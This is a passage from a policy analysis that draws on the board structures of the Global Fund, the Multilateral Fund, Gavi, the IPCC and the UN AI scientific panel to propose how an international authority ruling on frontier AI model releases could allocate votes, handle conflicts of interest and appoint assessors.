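The eight seats for donor governments are allocated by how much each constituency contributes. Under the Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018), the donors recalculate each constituency's share of contributions every three years, giving the most weight to recent payments. Any constituency that gives at least an eighth of the total (12.5%) is guaranteed a seat. The donors then divide the remaining share of contributions by the number of seats left to set the next threshold, and repeat this until they have filled all eight. In the document's example, one constituency gives 33% and takes the first seat, so the next threshold is the other 67% divided by seven, or about 9.6%.

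Under this formula, donors gain influence by giving more, but only up to a point. The constituency that gives 33% has one vote, the same as one that gives 10%. A new donor has the right to join a voting constituency once it has committed $200 million over two fundraising rounds, including at least $50 million in the first. Implementers have no equivalent way to gain representation. Their seven government seats are allocated by World Health Organization region, with one extra for Africa, and the allocation does not change when a disease spreads or a population grows.

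Donors can outvote even the United States, the largest of them. In February 2026 the Board approved $260 million for priorities outside the main country grants, although the United States reportedly did not support the decision (Djoko Kamgain, 2026, *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*). But donors also have influence outside the vote, because their contributions are voluntary and they can threaten to stop them. In October the Board chose Mark Dybul, an American, as its next executive director, and Sassmannshausen's sources say he has strong backing from the US administration. Dybul had run the Fund before, however, so American money may not have decided the appointment.

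*Is global health security worth 0.01% of our gross domestic product?* proposes replacing voluntary payments with agreed contributions from every country, rich or poor. A release authority would cost far less than a health fund and should rely on such contributions from the start. If its testing laboratories depended on donations from frontier states, those states could weaken a model's assessment by withholding money, without casting a vote.

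### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund, a body closer to regulation, also gives developing and developed countries equal votes. It pays developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the Montreal Protocol requires. Its executive committee has seven members from each group. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of all the votes and a majority in each group. With all 14 voting, it needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Four members of one group can block a decision, as at the Global Fund, but so can any five members.

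To qualify for the protocol's developing group, a country had to be a developing country and use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. An AI treaty could similarly admit a developing country to its developing group only while no company based there trained models using more than a set amount of computing power. China accepted the ozone test, which worked in its favour, but it would probably resist an AI test that put it in the same group as the United States.

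Developing countries had bargaining power when governments created this fund in 1990. China and India had not joined the protocol, and cuts in rich countries would have achieved much less if Chinese and Indian industries had expanded using the old chemicals. Rich governments therefore agreed to pay for their cooperation.

### Two groups for model releases

On a release authority, the counterparts of donors would be states whose companies apply to publish frontier models, and the counterparts of implementers would be states affected by the outcome. Only the United States and China clearly belong to the first group, whereas the Global Fund's donor seats represented about 20 high-income countries in 2016, according to *Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance*. If the two formed a group on their own, a two-thirds rule would give each a veto. The group could expand to ten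 by adding countries that make advanced chips or have established testing institutes. The United States and China would then need two allies to block a decision together.

Countries would also have to move between the groups as their industries changed. The Global Fund's donors do not let a government belong to both sides. In 2016, Brazil and China were still on the recipient side, although the Fund no longer supported them. Rivers saw countries such as China and India starting to give money as well as receive it, and thought this might justify abolishing the groups. Reviewing the membership every few years would be simpler, and would also keep a country that had begun developing frontier models from voting in the group for countries without applicants.

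The private sector's vote should not carry over, because AI companies would be ruling on their own industry's applications. The communities seat is harder to adapt. People living with HIV are an identifiable group with a clear interest in treatment, but almost anyone could benefit from an open model or suffer from its misuse. A hospital hit by a cyberattack and a small company building its products on open weights would both have good claims to the seat, and they might well vote in opposite ways.

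The larger doubt is whether countries without frontier developers contribute enough to sustain an equal share. The Global Fund's donors cannot run clinics in Malawi without Malawi's cooperation, and the ozone treaty needed China and India to join. But blocking a model's release depends mainly on the government with power over the developer. Other countries can report harms, test models in their own languages and stop a developer whose model was refused from setting up a subsidiary on their territory. These contributions are useful, but frontier states could manage without many of them until more countries had capable developers.

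For now, the case for giving developing countries an equal share is that they are exposed to the harm, which gives them a good claim but little bargaining power. Frontier states might still accept the double majority, because a developer whose release is blocked keeps its model and its paying customers. Chinese companies that compete by publishing their weights would lose more than American companies that sell access.

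Under a double majority, four of the developing countries' ten members could stop a release they thought dangerous, but all ten together could not obtain one that four members of the frontier group opposed. The rule would protect developing countries from a reckless approval but not from the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned of. One remedy would be to grant partial approval to a release that won seven votes in the developing countries' group but failed in the frontier group. The developer would keep the weights private but would have to offer supervised access, at a regulated price, to researchers and public services in developing countries.

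## The Gavi Board

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, gives votes on its Board to companies that make the vaccines it pays for. It also gives a third of the votes to independent members, who represent no organisation, whereas the Global Fund has no independent voting members. Gavi is a Swiss foundation in Geneva that helps the poorest countries vaccinate their populations. A government asks for a vaccine, and a committee of outside experts checks that the country can manage it. Gavi then pays, and UNICEF usually buys for many countries at once, which strengthens their bargaining position on price. Like the Global Fund, Gavi does not regulate anyone. Here, a "developing" country is one in the Board's five groups of recipient governments, and a "developing" vaccine maker is a member of the Developing Countries Vaccine Manufacturers Network (DCVMN).

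### Twenty-seven votes

Gavi's statutes (2018) allocate the seats as follows. The names come from Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026), a list prepared for the Board's July meeting.

| Group | Votes | Members in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing-country governments | 5 | Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Somalia; one seat with only an alternate, from Armenia |
| Donor governments | 5 | European Commission, Germany, Japan, Norway, United Kingdom |
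| International agencies | 3 | UNICEF, World Bank, World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | A senior adviser at the foundation |
| Vaccine makers, industrialised countries | 1 | A Pfizer executive |
| Vaccine makers, developing countries | 1 | Only an alternate, from Bio Farma in Indonesia |
| Research institutes | 1 | An epidemiologist |
| Civil society | 1 | A health adviser at the charity World Vision |
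| Independent members | 9 | Helen Clark, the chair, and eight others |

The chief executive also sits on the Board, without a vote. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting. When all 27 vote, 18 can pass a motion and ten can block it. The five developing-country governments have 19% of the votes, compared with 35% at the Global Fund. Donor governments have the same number of votes, so the two sides are equal here too, but each needs five allies to block a motion.

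The nine independent members are one vote short of being able to block a decision by themselves. The other 18 members, who represent interested parties, can pass a motion without them only by voting unanimously, so the independents have the deciding votes when those parties seriously disagree.

The statutes also provide that no Board decision binds the organisations represented on it. This is tolerable for a fund, because a donor that dislikes a decision can give less next time. A release authority's refusals, however, would have to bind governments.

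### Independent members

Gavi (2026) describes the Board's independent members as private individuals with no professional association with its work, who can judge proposals impartially and supply expertise in areas such as investment, auditing and fundraising. Almost all the other members have a stake in how Gavi spends its money. Donors provide it, developing-country governments receive it, WHO and UNICEF get some of it for helping those governments, and manufacturers earn it by selling vaccines.

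Under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020), the Board's Governance Committee decides which skills a vacancy calls for, runs the search and nominates a candidate, whom the Board appoints. The skills listed include accounting, law, marketing and health care. A release authority would need people who understand biological weapons or cyberattacks, and people who can weigh the benefits of open models for a hospital or a small business.

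The board's independent members can differ in how independent they are. In July 2026, one was a senior executive of Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, and another had a stepdaughter working at Pfizer's British business. Both members had disclosed these ties, and neither tie is evidence of bias.

The harder problem is that the existing Board chooses the independents, and developing-country governments have fewer than a fifth of its votes. Their caucus asked for more diversity among the independents. Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2025) records one concession, a place for a developing-country representative on the panel that recruits independents. That gives developing countries a say in the shortlist but no power to reject a candidate. On a release authority, each independent should need separate majorities from the developing countries and the frontier states.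 Otherwise, a third of the council could be officially neutral members from a few rich countries.

### Five groups of countries

Each of the five developing-country seats belongs to a group based on WHO's regions. Africa has two, one for English-speaking countries and one for French- and Portuguese-speaking countries. The Eastern Mediterranean has one, South East Asia and the Western Pacific share one, and the Americas and Europe share one. Each group decides how to rotate its seat among its members and can replace its representative at any time. If countries in a group cannot agree who is entitled to the seat, the Governance Committee makes a recommendation to the Board.

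The alternate usually comes from a different country. Ghana is Ethiopia's alternate, Pakistan is Somalia's and Bhutan is Indonesia's. The member and the alternate can both attend meetings, so ten governments can follow the Board's work through five seats. A release authority should copy this, because a country that has spent two years as an alternate will already know how to read a file when it takes over the vote.

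In April 2025 the Governance Committee proposed allocating seats by the four categories Gavi uses to run its programmes, instead of by region: high-impact countries, fragile and conflict-affected countries, core countries, and middle-income countries (Gavi, 2025). The chief executive, Sania Nishtar, argued that middle-income countries had too many seats and African countries too few. Others warned that countries in a very small category would each have too much influence, and said that neighbouring countries with a common language find it easier to choose a representative.

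The developing countries themselves chose to keep the regional groups. Representatives chosen by region may favour the system that gave them their seats, but their preference is still relevant to an AI authority. A treaty could instead group countries by need, for example by putting those without data centres together, which would give each representative a clearer interest to defend. Governments would probably resist this, as they did at the WTO, so regional groups are a safer choice.

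### How much influence developing countries have

The evidence on this is thin, and much of it comes from Gavi's own committees. Gavi's *Governance Committee meeting* (2026), the minutes for 24 March, records the committee's discussion of the developing countries' request for stronger representation and more leadership posts. Officials from Germany, Norway and the European Commission attended, along with a Pfizer executive and people from WHO, UNICEF and the Gates Foundation. No one from a developing-country government attended. The committee supported a stronger voice for these countries but was wary of enlarging the Board.

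The committee agreed on 10 March to seek an outside firm to evaluate the Board. Its members disagreed about whether the firm should improve the present structure or consider replacing it. Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026), presented in July, describes the scope of the evaluation but gives no findings.

The closest independent research concerns COVAX, the scheme Gavi helped run to distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Nunes (2025), in *I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised*, drew on 109 documents and 23 interviews with people from health partnerships, civil society, universities and companies, and found weak transparency and accountability and limited engagement with civil society. Experience at Gavi had influenced how COVAX was governed, but COVAX had its own structure and operated in an emergency, so the findings are only indirect evidence about Gavi's Board.

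Developing countries did win one of the posts they wanted. Gavi (2026) announced in July that Mekdes Daba, Ethiopia's health minister, would become vice-chair of the Board and chair of the Governance Committee on 1 October. Under the 2020 procedures, a vice-chair who represents a constituency passes the constituency's Board vote to the alternate, who in this case is from Ghana, and may not argue for the constituency in debate. Neither the vice-chair nor an alternate can vote on the Governance Committee. The constituency, English-speaking Africa, therefore gained influence over the committee's agenda but not a vote on the committee. A release authority that offered a developing country the chair should let another member of that country's group speak and vote in every body the chair presides over.

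### The American seat

Funding changed which donors sat on Gavi's Board in 2026. Gavi's fundraising round for 2026–2030 fell about $2 billion short of its $11.9 billion goal, and it cut its staff from 643 to 440, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. The United States made no pledge. It had a Board member in December 2025, according to Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2025), but none by July 2026. A Gavi spokesperson said in Devex's *Scoop* that the donors organise themselves and allocate their seats by financial commitments for each period.

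The donors kept all five of their seats after the American departure. Australia and South Korea, which had shared the American seat, joined Germany's group. The European Commission, which had been the alternate in Germany's group, took the fifth seat as head of a new group with France, Spain, Greece and Portugal. Developing countries gained no seats, because the statutes fix the number on each side, and changing the statutes requires the approval of the Swiss authority that supervises foundations.

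Gavi can buy vaccines without the United States, though fewer of them. A release authority that removed the United States for not paying would lose the government best placed to enforce its refusals against American developers. The authority would do better to suspend a non-paying state's vote on the budget but not its vote on releases.

### Why vaccine makers have seats

At a summit in 1998, a pharmaceutical industry representative asked why companies should spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an AIDS vaccine when nobody was buying existing vaccines for poor countries. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) recounts how Gavi's founders responded by promising to buy vaccines. The Gates Foundation offered $750 million. Manufacturers were on the Board from its first meeting in October 1999, and the industry later got two seats, one for manufacturers from industrialised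 countries and one for those from developing countries.

Manufacturers know things a buyer needs to know, such as how long it takes to expand production and what would persuade a company to lower its price. Companies and others told Gavi that it could have done much more to influence the market in its first ten years, when it relied mainly on bulk buying. It then began to offer longer contracts, payment in advance and guaranteed volumes. In 2012 two makers of rotavirus vaccine cut their prices by two-thirds under such terms. The following year an Indian company agreed to supply a vaccine against five diseases for $1.19 a dose, when the average price had been $2.17. This doesn't prove that companies needed votes, since they could have given the same advice as consultants.

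The Indian contract shows why one industry seat would not have been enough. A new supplier from a developing country wants Gavi to open the market, while an established company may prefer to protect its share. Under the DCVMN (2014) rules, the network's executive committee selects its Board member from the chief executives and senior vice-presidents of member companies. The seat rotates, every three years as of 2014, and the term can be extended if nobody else comes forward.

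### When a member must withdraw

Conflicts of interest were rare before 2009 because Gavi had two boards. The interested parties set strategy on one, and people serving in a personal capacity controlled the money on the other. The two then merged, so companies sat on the board that decided what to buy.

The Board's first solution, in 2011, was to send both manufacturers' delegations out of the room before it discussed whether to fund vaccines against additional diseases. The companies thought this was too harsh. They could have explained production times, and they pointed out that other members also had an interest in the result. Later, the Board let them stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. Klabbers reports that the same approach came to cover any organisation that might receive money from a decision. International agencies had been reluctant to accept this, and they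 commonly thought that only an entity seeking profit could have a conflict of interest.

Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) covers personal and family ties as well as institutional ones. Members must declare their interests when they join, every year, and whenever a new one arises. Someone who moves from one organisation on the Board to another counts as tied to the old one for 12 months. The consequences of an interest depend on the case, and Gavi's *Guidance and Procedure Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* works through non-binding examples.

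| Situation | What the member may do |
|---|---|
| The Board is allocating money to the member's organisation | Make a statement, then stay silent and not vote; the chair may ask the member to leave for the vote |
| The member competed with others in the same constituency for a contract | Make a statement, then leave |
| The member has a business contract with a bidder | Leave for the discussion and vote, unless the chair invites a statement |
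| A decision affects a programme in a developing-country member's own country | Hand over to the alternate |

An exemption lets developing-country governments speak and vote on funding policies that benefit them all. They must step aside only when a decision is specifically about a programme in their own country. Without the exemption, they would have to abstain on most of what the Board does. A release authority needs the same distinction. Kenya should be able to vote on a model that Kenyan companies hope to use, but an applicant's own government should not vote on the application.

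That would go further than the Seabed Authority, which does not bar a sponsoring state from voting. The United States would probably object, but it would give up only the power to help approve an American release, since it could still forbid one under its own law. The frontier group would need more than two members, or China alone would cast the group's vote on every American application.

Gavi counts only members who vote when it calculates a majority, so if both manufacturers withdraw, 17 of the remaining 25 votes can pass a motion. If a treaty required a share of the whole council, each withdrawal would have the same effect as a vote against the release. The treaty should instead define the majority as a share of the members who are not required to withdraw.

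### AI developers on a council that judges them

Vaccine makers can vote on much of Gavi's business, including its strategy and the choice of chief executive. A release authority's council would spend most of its time on applications from AI developers, and under Gavi's rules a developer could rarely vote on them. It would have to withdraw from its own case, and it would have an interest in most of the others. A company that sells access to a closed model, for example, gains when the council refuses a free competitor. An open-weight developer might want a rival's model approved as a precedent, or refused to keep it off the market. Even a vote on testing standards would affect every developer's costs.

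In 2012, manufacturers kept their seats on the Gavi Board but decided not to seek reappointment to the smaller Executive Committee, which Gavi has since abolished. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI “strengthens governance structure”* (2012) quotes the Board's chair welcoming the move because it would simplify discussions and decisions.

AI developers should therefore have a right to be heard but no votes. They can explain how a model behaves after someone removes its safeguards, or whether a narrower release is technically possible. Three advisory places would cover the main interests: one for developers that keep their weights private, one for those that publish them, and one for companies in developing countries that publish small models or adapt other people's. These last companies could tell the council whether paid access is a realistic substitute for a model they can run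 themselves, which neither a frontier developer nor a diplomat is likely to know.

Limiting the third place to companies based outside the frontier states would prevent the largest publishers of open weights from being represented twice. If it were open to any developer from a developing country, Alibaba could claim it under either UN list. The companies could choose their representative as the vaccine makers do, by rotation through an association, but the alternate should come from a different firm. In July 2026 both the member and the alternate for manufacturers in industrialised countries worked for Pfizer, so a conflict involving Pfizer would have disqualified both.

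The authority would need to limit access to documents more strictly than Gavi does, to protect developers' trade secrets. Industry advisers should see only a summary of a competitor's file and leave before the council discusses the rest.

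## The IPCC and regional balance among experts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for 195 member states but makes no rulings, so it is a better guide to how a release authority could appoint its technical assessors than to how its council should vote. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the panel in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to cut emissions, and each produces a large report every five to seven years. Volunteer scientists write the reports by reviewing published research, and do no new research for the panel.

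According to Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, the IPCC's rulebook requires its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". A release authority's assessors would need similar restraint, because governments would make the ruling. The UN's new scientific panel on AI was partly modelled on the IPCC. The IPCC's election rules do not define a developing country, and its statistics on authors combine developing countries with economies in transition.

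### How governments elect the Bureau

Governments elect a Bureau of 34 scientists to lead each assessment. Its members serve until about a year after the assessment is complete. The Chair represents no region, and the election rules of the IPCC (2023) divide the other 33 places among six geographical regions.

| Region | Member states | Bureau places | Member states per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 7.7 |
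| Asia | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| South America | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Europe | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |

Africa has the fewest places per member state, as it does on the IAEA's Board. The regional quotas guarantee developing countries less than they seem to, because only Africa and South America, which together have 11 of the 33 places, consist entirely of countries that UNCTAD lists as developing. Haiti's region has four places and includes the United States and Canada. Tuvalu's region also has four and includes Australia and Singapore.

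The location of a country's capital determines its region, so no country has to persuade its neighbours to admit it. Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria are all in the Europe region. That grouping is geographically odd, but the rule avoids the problem that has left some IAEA members unable to win an elected seat.

Only governments can nominate candidates for the Bureau. Each government has one vote in a secret ballot, and a candidate needs a simple majority of the valid votes. If nobody gets a majority, the top two go to a second ballot. Governments elect the Chair first, then three vice-chairs, then the heads of the working groups and finally the groups' vice-chairs. Once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates drop out of later ballots, regardless of their qualifications.

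Every region must also have a place in each working group and on the Executive Committee. If a region has no place in a working group, the panel adds one. Without this rule, a region could receive its full quota in the group that mattered least to it.

The system's rules are fair, but following them is tiring. At the last election, in July 2023, each round could change the list of candidates for the next, and the meeting ran well over time. Some delegates had to catch flights before the voting ended, according to IISD's *IPCC elects new chair, bureaux to guide its work for 7th assessment*. The panel still filled its posts because it could settle disagreements about whom to elect by voting.

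### Two co-chairs for each working group

Two co-chairs lead each working group. One must come from a developing country, and at least one must come from a country that is ready to host the group's technical support unit, the staff who help the co-chairs manage the work. In practice, these conditions tend to pair a scientist from a rich country with one from a developing country. Bart van den Hurk, from the Netherlands, and Winston Chow, from Singapore, co-chair the group on impacts. Singapore counts as a developing country here too, despite its wealth.

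Co-chairs with equal titles may not have equal influence if one co-chair's government employs the support staff. That government can also withdraw the staff suddenly. In February 2025 the US government stopped the ten staff supporting the group on emissions from doing any IPCC work, according to press reports cited in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The group's American co-chair, Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, also missed that month's session. She was back in her role at the March 2026 session.

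Two people could lead a release authority's assessment of each model, one from a country with frontier AI developers and one from a country without them. The authority should employ their support staff itself, so that no government could halt an assessment by recalling staff.

### How the Bureau selects authors

Scientists who want to write a report apply to their country's "national focal point", often the environment ministry or weather service, or someone else nominates them. The focal point sends some of the names to the IPCC. Organisations with observer status can also nominate people. The Bureau members responsible for each working group then choose its authors. According to the UK government's call for applicants, *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025), they consider expertise and the range of views, geography, gender, and the mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience.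 No region has a fixed number of authors.

For the seventh assessment, now under way, the Bureau chose 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees. The IPCC announced in August 2025 that 51% of those chosen came from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 44% for the sixth assessment, which had 721 authors. The share of women rose from 33% to 46%.

The Bureau had more than five nominees for every place, which gave it plenty of room to improve the balance, but it could only choose from the names it received. *Order of scientific assessment*, a scholarly chapter on the selection process, notes that some qualified experts do not know about it and some governments nominate nobody. A ministry can also leave out a scientist whose work embarrasses it. Russia wants governments to have more influence over the selection, and complained in March 2026 that the latest one had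 been unfair to it.

### Where the authors work

The IPCC's figure of 51% depends on whether authors are counted by citizenship or by where they work. In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, an analysis of the author list published by the news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) found that half the authors were citizens of the "global south", defined as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Japan, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. Only 42% worked at institutions there, though this was still a record for the panel's main assessment reports. The IPCC's figure is close to the share by citizenship, so the panel probably counts authors that way.

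The difference comes from authors who work outside their country of citizenship. Of the 59 authors working in Britain, 28 were citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian authors worked outside India. IPCC scientists had told Carbon Brief that experts from the global south often find it easier to apply through an institution in the north. Saudi Arabia had the opposite pattern, with 13 authors at its institutions but only five who were Saudi citizens.

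Africa gained much less from the selection than the overall figure suggests. Fixed quotas give it a fifth of the regional places on the Bureau, which selects the authors, but it had only about 70 authors, roughly a tenth of the total. Ten of them came from the University of Cape Town. Europe has a quarter of the Bureau's regional places and had more than 200 authors, at least 30% of the total.

Panama, India and Saudi Arabia objected at the March 2026 session that an equal split between developed and developing countries is not balanced, because developing countries far outnumber developed ones and have most of the world's people. This objection would be decisive if authors represented populations, but it is weaker because their job is to judge evidence. A report on droughts in the Sahel still needs authors who know the region.

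Authors also need access to research and time to work on the report. The panel has tried to give authors from developing countries wider access to scientific literature, and Saudi Arabia has asked for fuller use of research from the global south. According to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*, 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition are helping the chapter teams. They mainly provide technical support and coordination, so they gain experience but have little say over the findings.

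A release authority that set a quota for assessors would have to decide whether to count them by citizenship or by workplace. A Kenyan engineer at a laboratory in London may understand Kenya's hospitals and banks well, but the equipment and most of the experience stay in London. Workplace is the better test, because one purpose of the quota is to leave developing countries with people who can read a technical file. The authority could require several years' work in the country, which would stop a rich institute from obtaining a quota place by hiring someone for a few months.

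### Line-by-line approval and who attends

Experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone comment in a third round. Governments then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but they accept the much longer full report without negotiating each sentence. Governments have a reason to stand by the summary because each has had a chance to object to every line. Because the panel works by consensus, a few governments can also hold up wording they dislike.

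Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) describes how hard consensus had become even on routine matters. One working group had attached an account of a workshop on climate tipping points to its progress report. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, demanded that the account be deleted, although the panel's legal officer confirmed that progress reports did not imply the panel's endorsement. France also disliked parts of the account but opposed deleting it. The panel moved on without formally taking note of the progress report. It also failed to approve the records of its three previous sessions, because governments disagreed about whether the records should name the countries that had spoken or say how many had supported each view.

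Consensus protects only the governments that attend. Of the 195 members, 124 attended the session in Hangzhou in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). When the meeting ran over, many of the smallest delegations left, mostly from small island states and the least developed countries, and the others took the final decisions without them. Only 106 attended the Bangkok session in March 2026, so nearly half the members were not there to object.

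Having governments approve the assessment of an AI model line by line would be a serious mistake. The United States or China could hold out for weaker wording about a company based there, and the council would then vote on a negotiated text instead of the assessors' findings. Governments should be able to question the assessors, attach comments and ask for another test, but not edit the findings. They should be able to do this remotely, so that a small delegation can still take part when a meeting overruns.

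### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The panel's longest current dispute is about when to publish its reports. In January 2024 governments agreed to complete the seventh assessment's final, combined report in 2029, but not on dates for the three working-group reports. Many governments wanted all three in 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. The stocktake will end at a UN climate summit late that year and should influence the next round of national targets.

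India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya asked for more time on grounds of inclusion, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network. India wanted scientists from developing countries to participate meaningfully. Saudi Arabia argued that overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments with few staff, and Kenya insisted on adequate representation. Russia argued instead that authors and reviewers needed time to do the work properly.

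Other developing countries wanted the reports sooner. The Alliance of Small Island States and the Least Developed Countries group both pushed for 2028, and Antigua and Barbuda proposed publishing all three reports by April of that year (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). These countries have some of the smallest delegations, so a rushed review would be hard on them too. But they are highly exposed to climate change and had more to lose from a stocktake without the latest science. A Pacific climate envoy called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports (Carbon Brief, 2026, *Q&A*).

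Some delegates doubted that inclusion was the real reason for delay. Three of them told Climate Home, in a report carried by PINA, that China and some other high-income developing countries feared the findings would put them under pressure to cut emissions. This is weak evidence, because the delegates were anonymous and were describing other governments' motives, and it does not explain Kenya's position very well. Still, a government can have both a good argument about inclusion and an unstated motive for delay.

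Governments spent nearly three years on a fairly small difference in dates. They narrowed seven options to four at the session in Addis Ababa in October 2026. All four scheduled the physical science report for April or May 2028. One of the faster options put the other two reports in July and September 2028. The slowest, based on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, put them in April and July 2029, so the last report would appear ten months later. A compromise would have put the second report in September 2028 and the third in February 2029, but governments did not agree on that either.

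The Chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session after this sixth failure, and governments had not agreed a budget either. They resumed online in December and agreed a budget for 2027 early on the 4th. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they put off the timetable until their next meeting in person, in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the panel's announcement "misleading" because the work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

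Skea had warned in April that the panel could finish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if it settled the timetable before the end of 2026. Each session that ended without a decision made the faster timetables harder to meet, so the governments that wanted a later date may get one without winning agreement for it.

The dispute also shows that appointing more authors from developing countries does not make those countries agree on what they want from an assessment. They had just received their largest share of authors in the panel's history, and their governments still disagreed about whether a faster report would include or exclude them. A release authority would have similar arguments. A government with two AI specialists might ask for another month to examine a file, while a neighbour whose hospitals wanted the model would object to the delay.

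### The American withdrawal

The United States missed an IPCC session for the first time in February 2025, and in January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the country to leave the panel. American scientists continued to take part. The Bureau had already chosen 55 authors working in the United States for the seventh assessment, more than from any other country except Britain but down from 74 in the sixth. Only one of the 55 was from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, compared with eight in the previous assessment.

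Many of the others probably got in because governments are not the only bodies that can nominate experts. A release authority should also let scientific academies and other independent bodies nominate assessors. An American specialist in biological weapons would be just as useful if the US government refused to nominate anyone, though developers would still have to give the assessors access to their models.

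The loss of American funding could do more damage. Carbon Brief estimates that the United States had provided about 30% of the voluntary contributions to the panel's budget since 1988, more than 53 million Swiss francs and over four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. In March 2026 the panel's trust fund was on course to run out by 2028. The American withdrawal only partly explains this, because the panel had been spending more than it received for several years. Other countries increased their payments after the first Trump administration cut American funding in 2017, and could do so again.

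Developing countries would be among the first to suffer from a shortage of money, because the trust fund helps pay for their officials and scientists to attend. The secretariat's options for saving money include holding fewer activities and more online meetings. Saudi Arabia argues that online talks cannot replace negotiating in person and that poor connections put some delegations at a disadvantage. An online session is still better than one that a small country cannot afford to attend. If a rich member withdraws, poorer countries' representation can weaken even if the rules on seats don't change.

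### Regional quotas for AI assessors

The IPCC's Bureau shows that governments can apply regional quotas to scientific appointments and still fill the posts. A release authority should extend the quotas to its assessors, because the IPCC's looser commitment to balance among report authors left Africa with about a tenth of them. It could set a minimum for each region across the whole body of assessors and still require every candidate to be qualified in a particular field. Each team examining a model should also include people from several regions. Otherwise, assessors from developing countries could spend their time on minor cases while a few laboratories in rich countries tested the frontier models.

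Recruiting a new team for every developer's application would take the authority too long. Britain invited experts to apply to write the IPCC's seventh assessment in March 2025, and the IPCC announced the authors in August. To rule within weeks, the authority would need a standing list of assessors whose qualifications and conflicts of interest had already been checked. It could then assemble a team in a few days.

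The assessors would not need to reach a consensus. If eight of ten thought that a model gave substantial help to someone making a pathogen and two disagreed, the council should receive both opinions with the evidence for each. A forced compromise might hide a disagreement that governments needed to know about. The team should have a deadline for its report, with extra time only for a specific test that could change the result.

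The council should also have to vote by a fixed date, whether or not its members agree. Delay at the IPCC helped the governments that wanted later reports. If a release authority kept weights private until it approved them, delay would likewise help anyone who wanted a refusal. A government that could prevent a vote could block a model without defending its decision.

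## The UN scientific panel on AI and how its experts were appointed

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts from every region. The panel advises governments and cannot rule on any model's release, but a release authority could learn from how the UN chose its members. Governments elect the Seabed Authority's commission and the IPCC's Bureau, and the head of the IAEA hires its inspectors. For the AI panel, by contrast, the UN let anyone apply, and the Secretary-General then proposed a single list to the General Assembly. The panel's rules mention developing countries without defining them, so "developing" here follows UNCTAD's list.

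### The panel's rules

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or company. UN employees are ineligible. The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.

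The resolution calls for balance by region and gender but sets no quota for either. An earlier United Nations draft did not mention geography in the clause creating the panel. The draft circulated on 24 June added the words "balanced geographic representation" to that clause (United Nations, 2025). Without quotas, whoever draws up the list of experts decides what "balanced" means.

The panel must produce an annual report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can cover only civilian AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* confirms that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. The panel could therefore summarise what researchers know about open-weight models, but could not advise a council to approve or refuse one.

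Governments disagreed over how much control to keep over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. The developing countries' concern was reasonable because a government can nominate a good scientist whom an international search would miss. But a government can also keep its critics off the list, as some ministries can at the IPCC. Under the final text, individuals apply for themselves and the Secretary-General gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

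### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required a form and a CV of up to three pages, and listed fields ranging from machine learning and AI safety to agriculture, ethics and international law. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place. Applicants had to write in English, which probably discouraged some good candidates. The position is unpaid, and a professor with a light teaching load can find time for it more easily than someone who runs a small laboratory.

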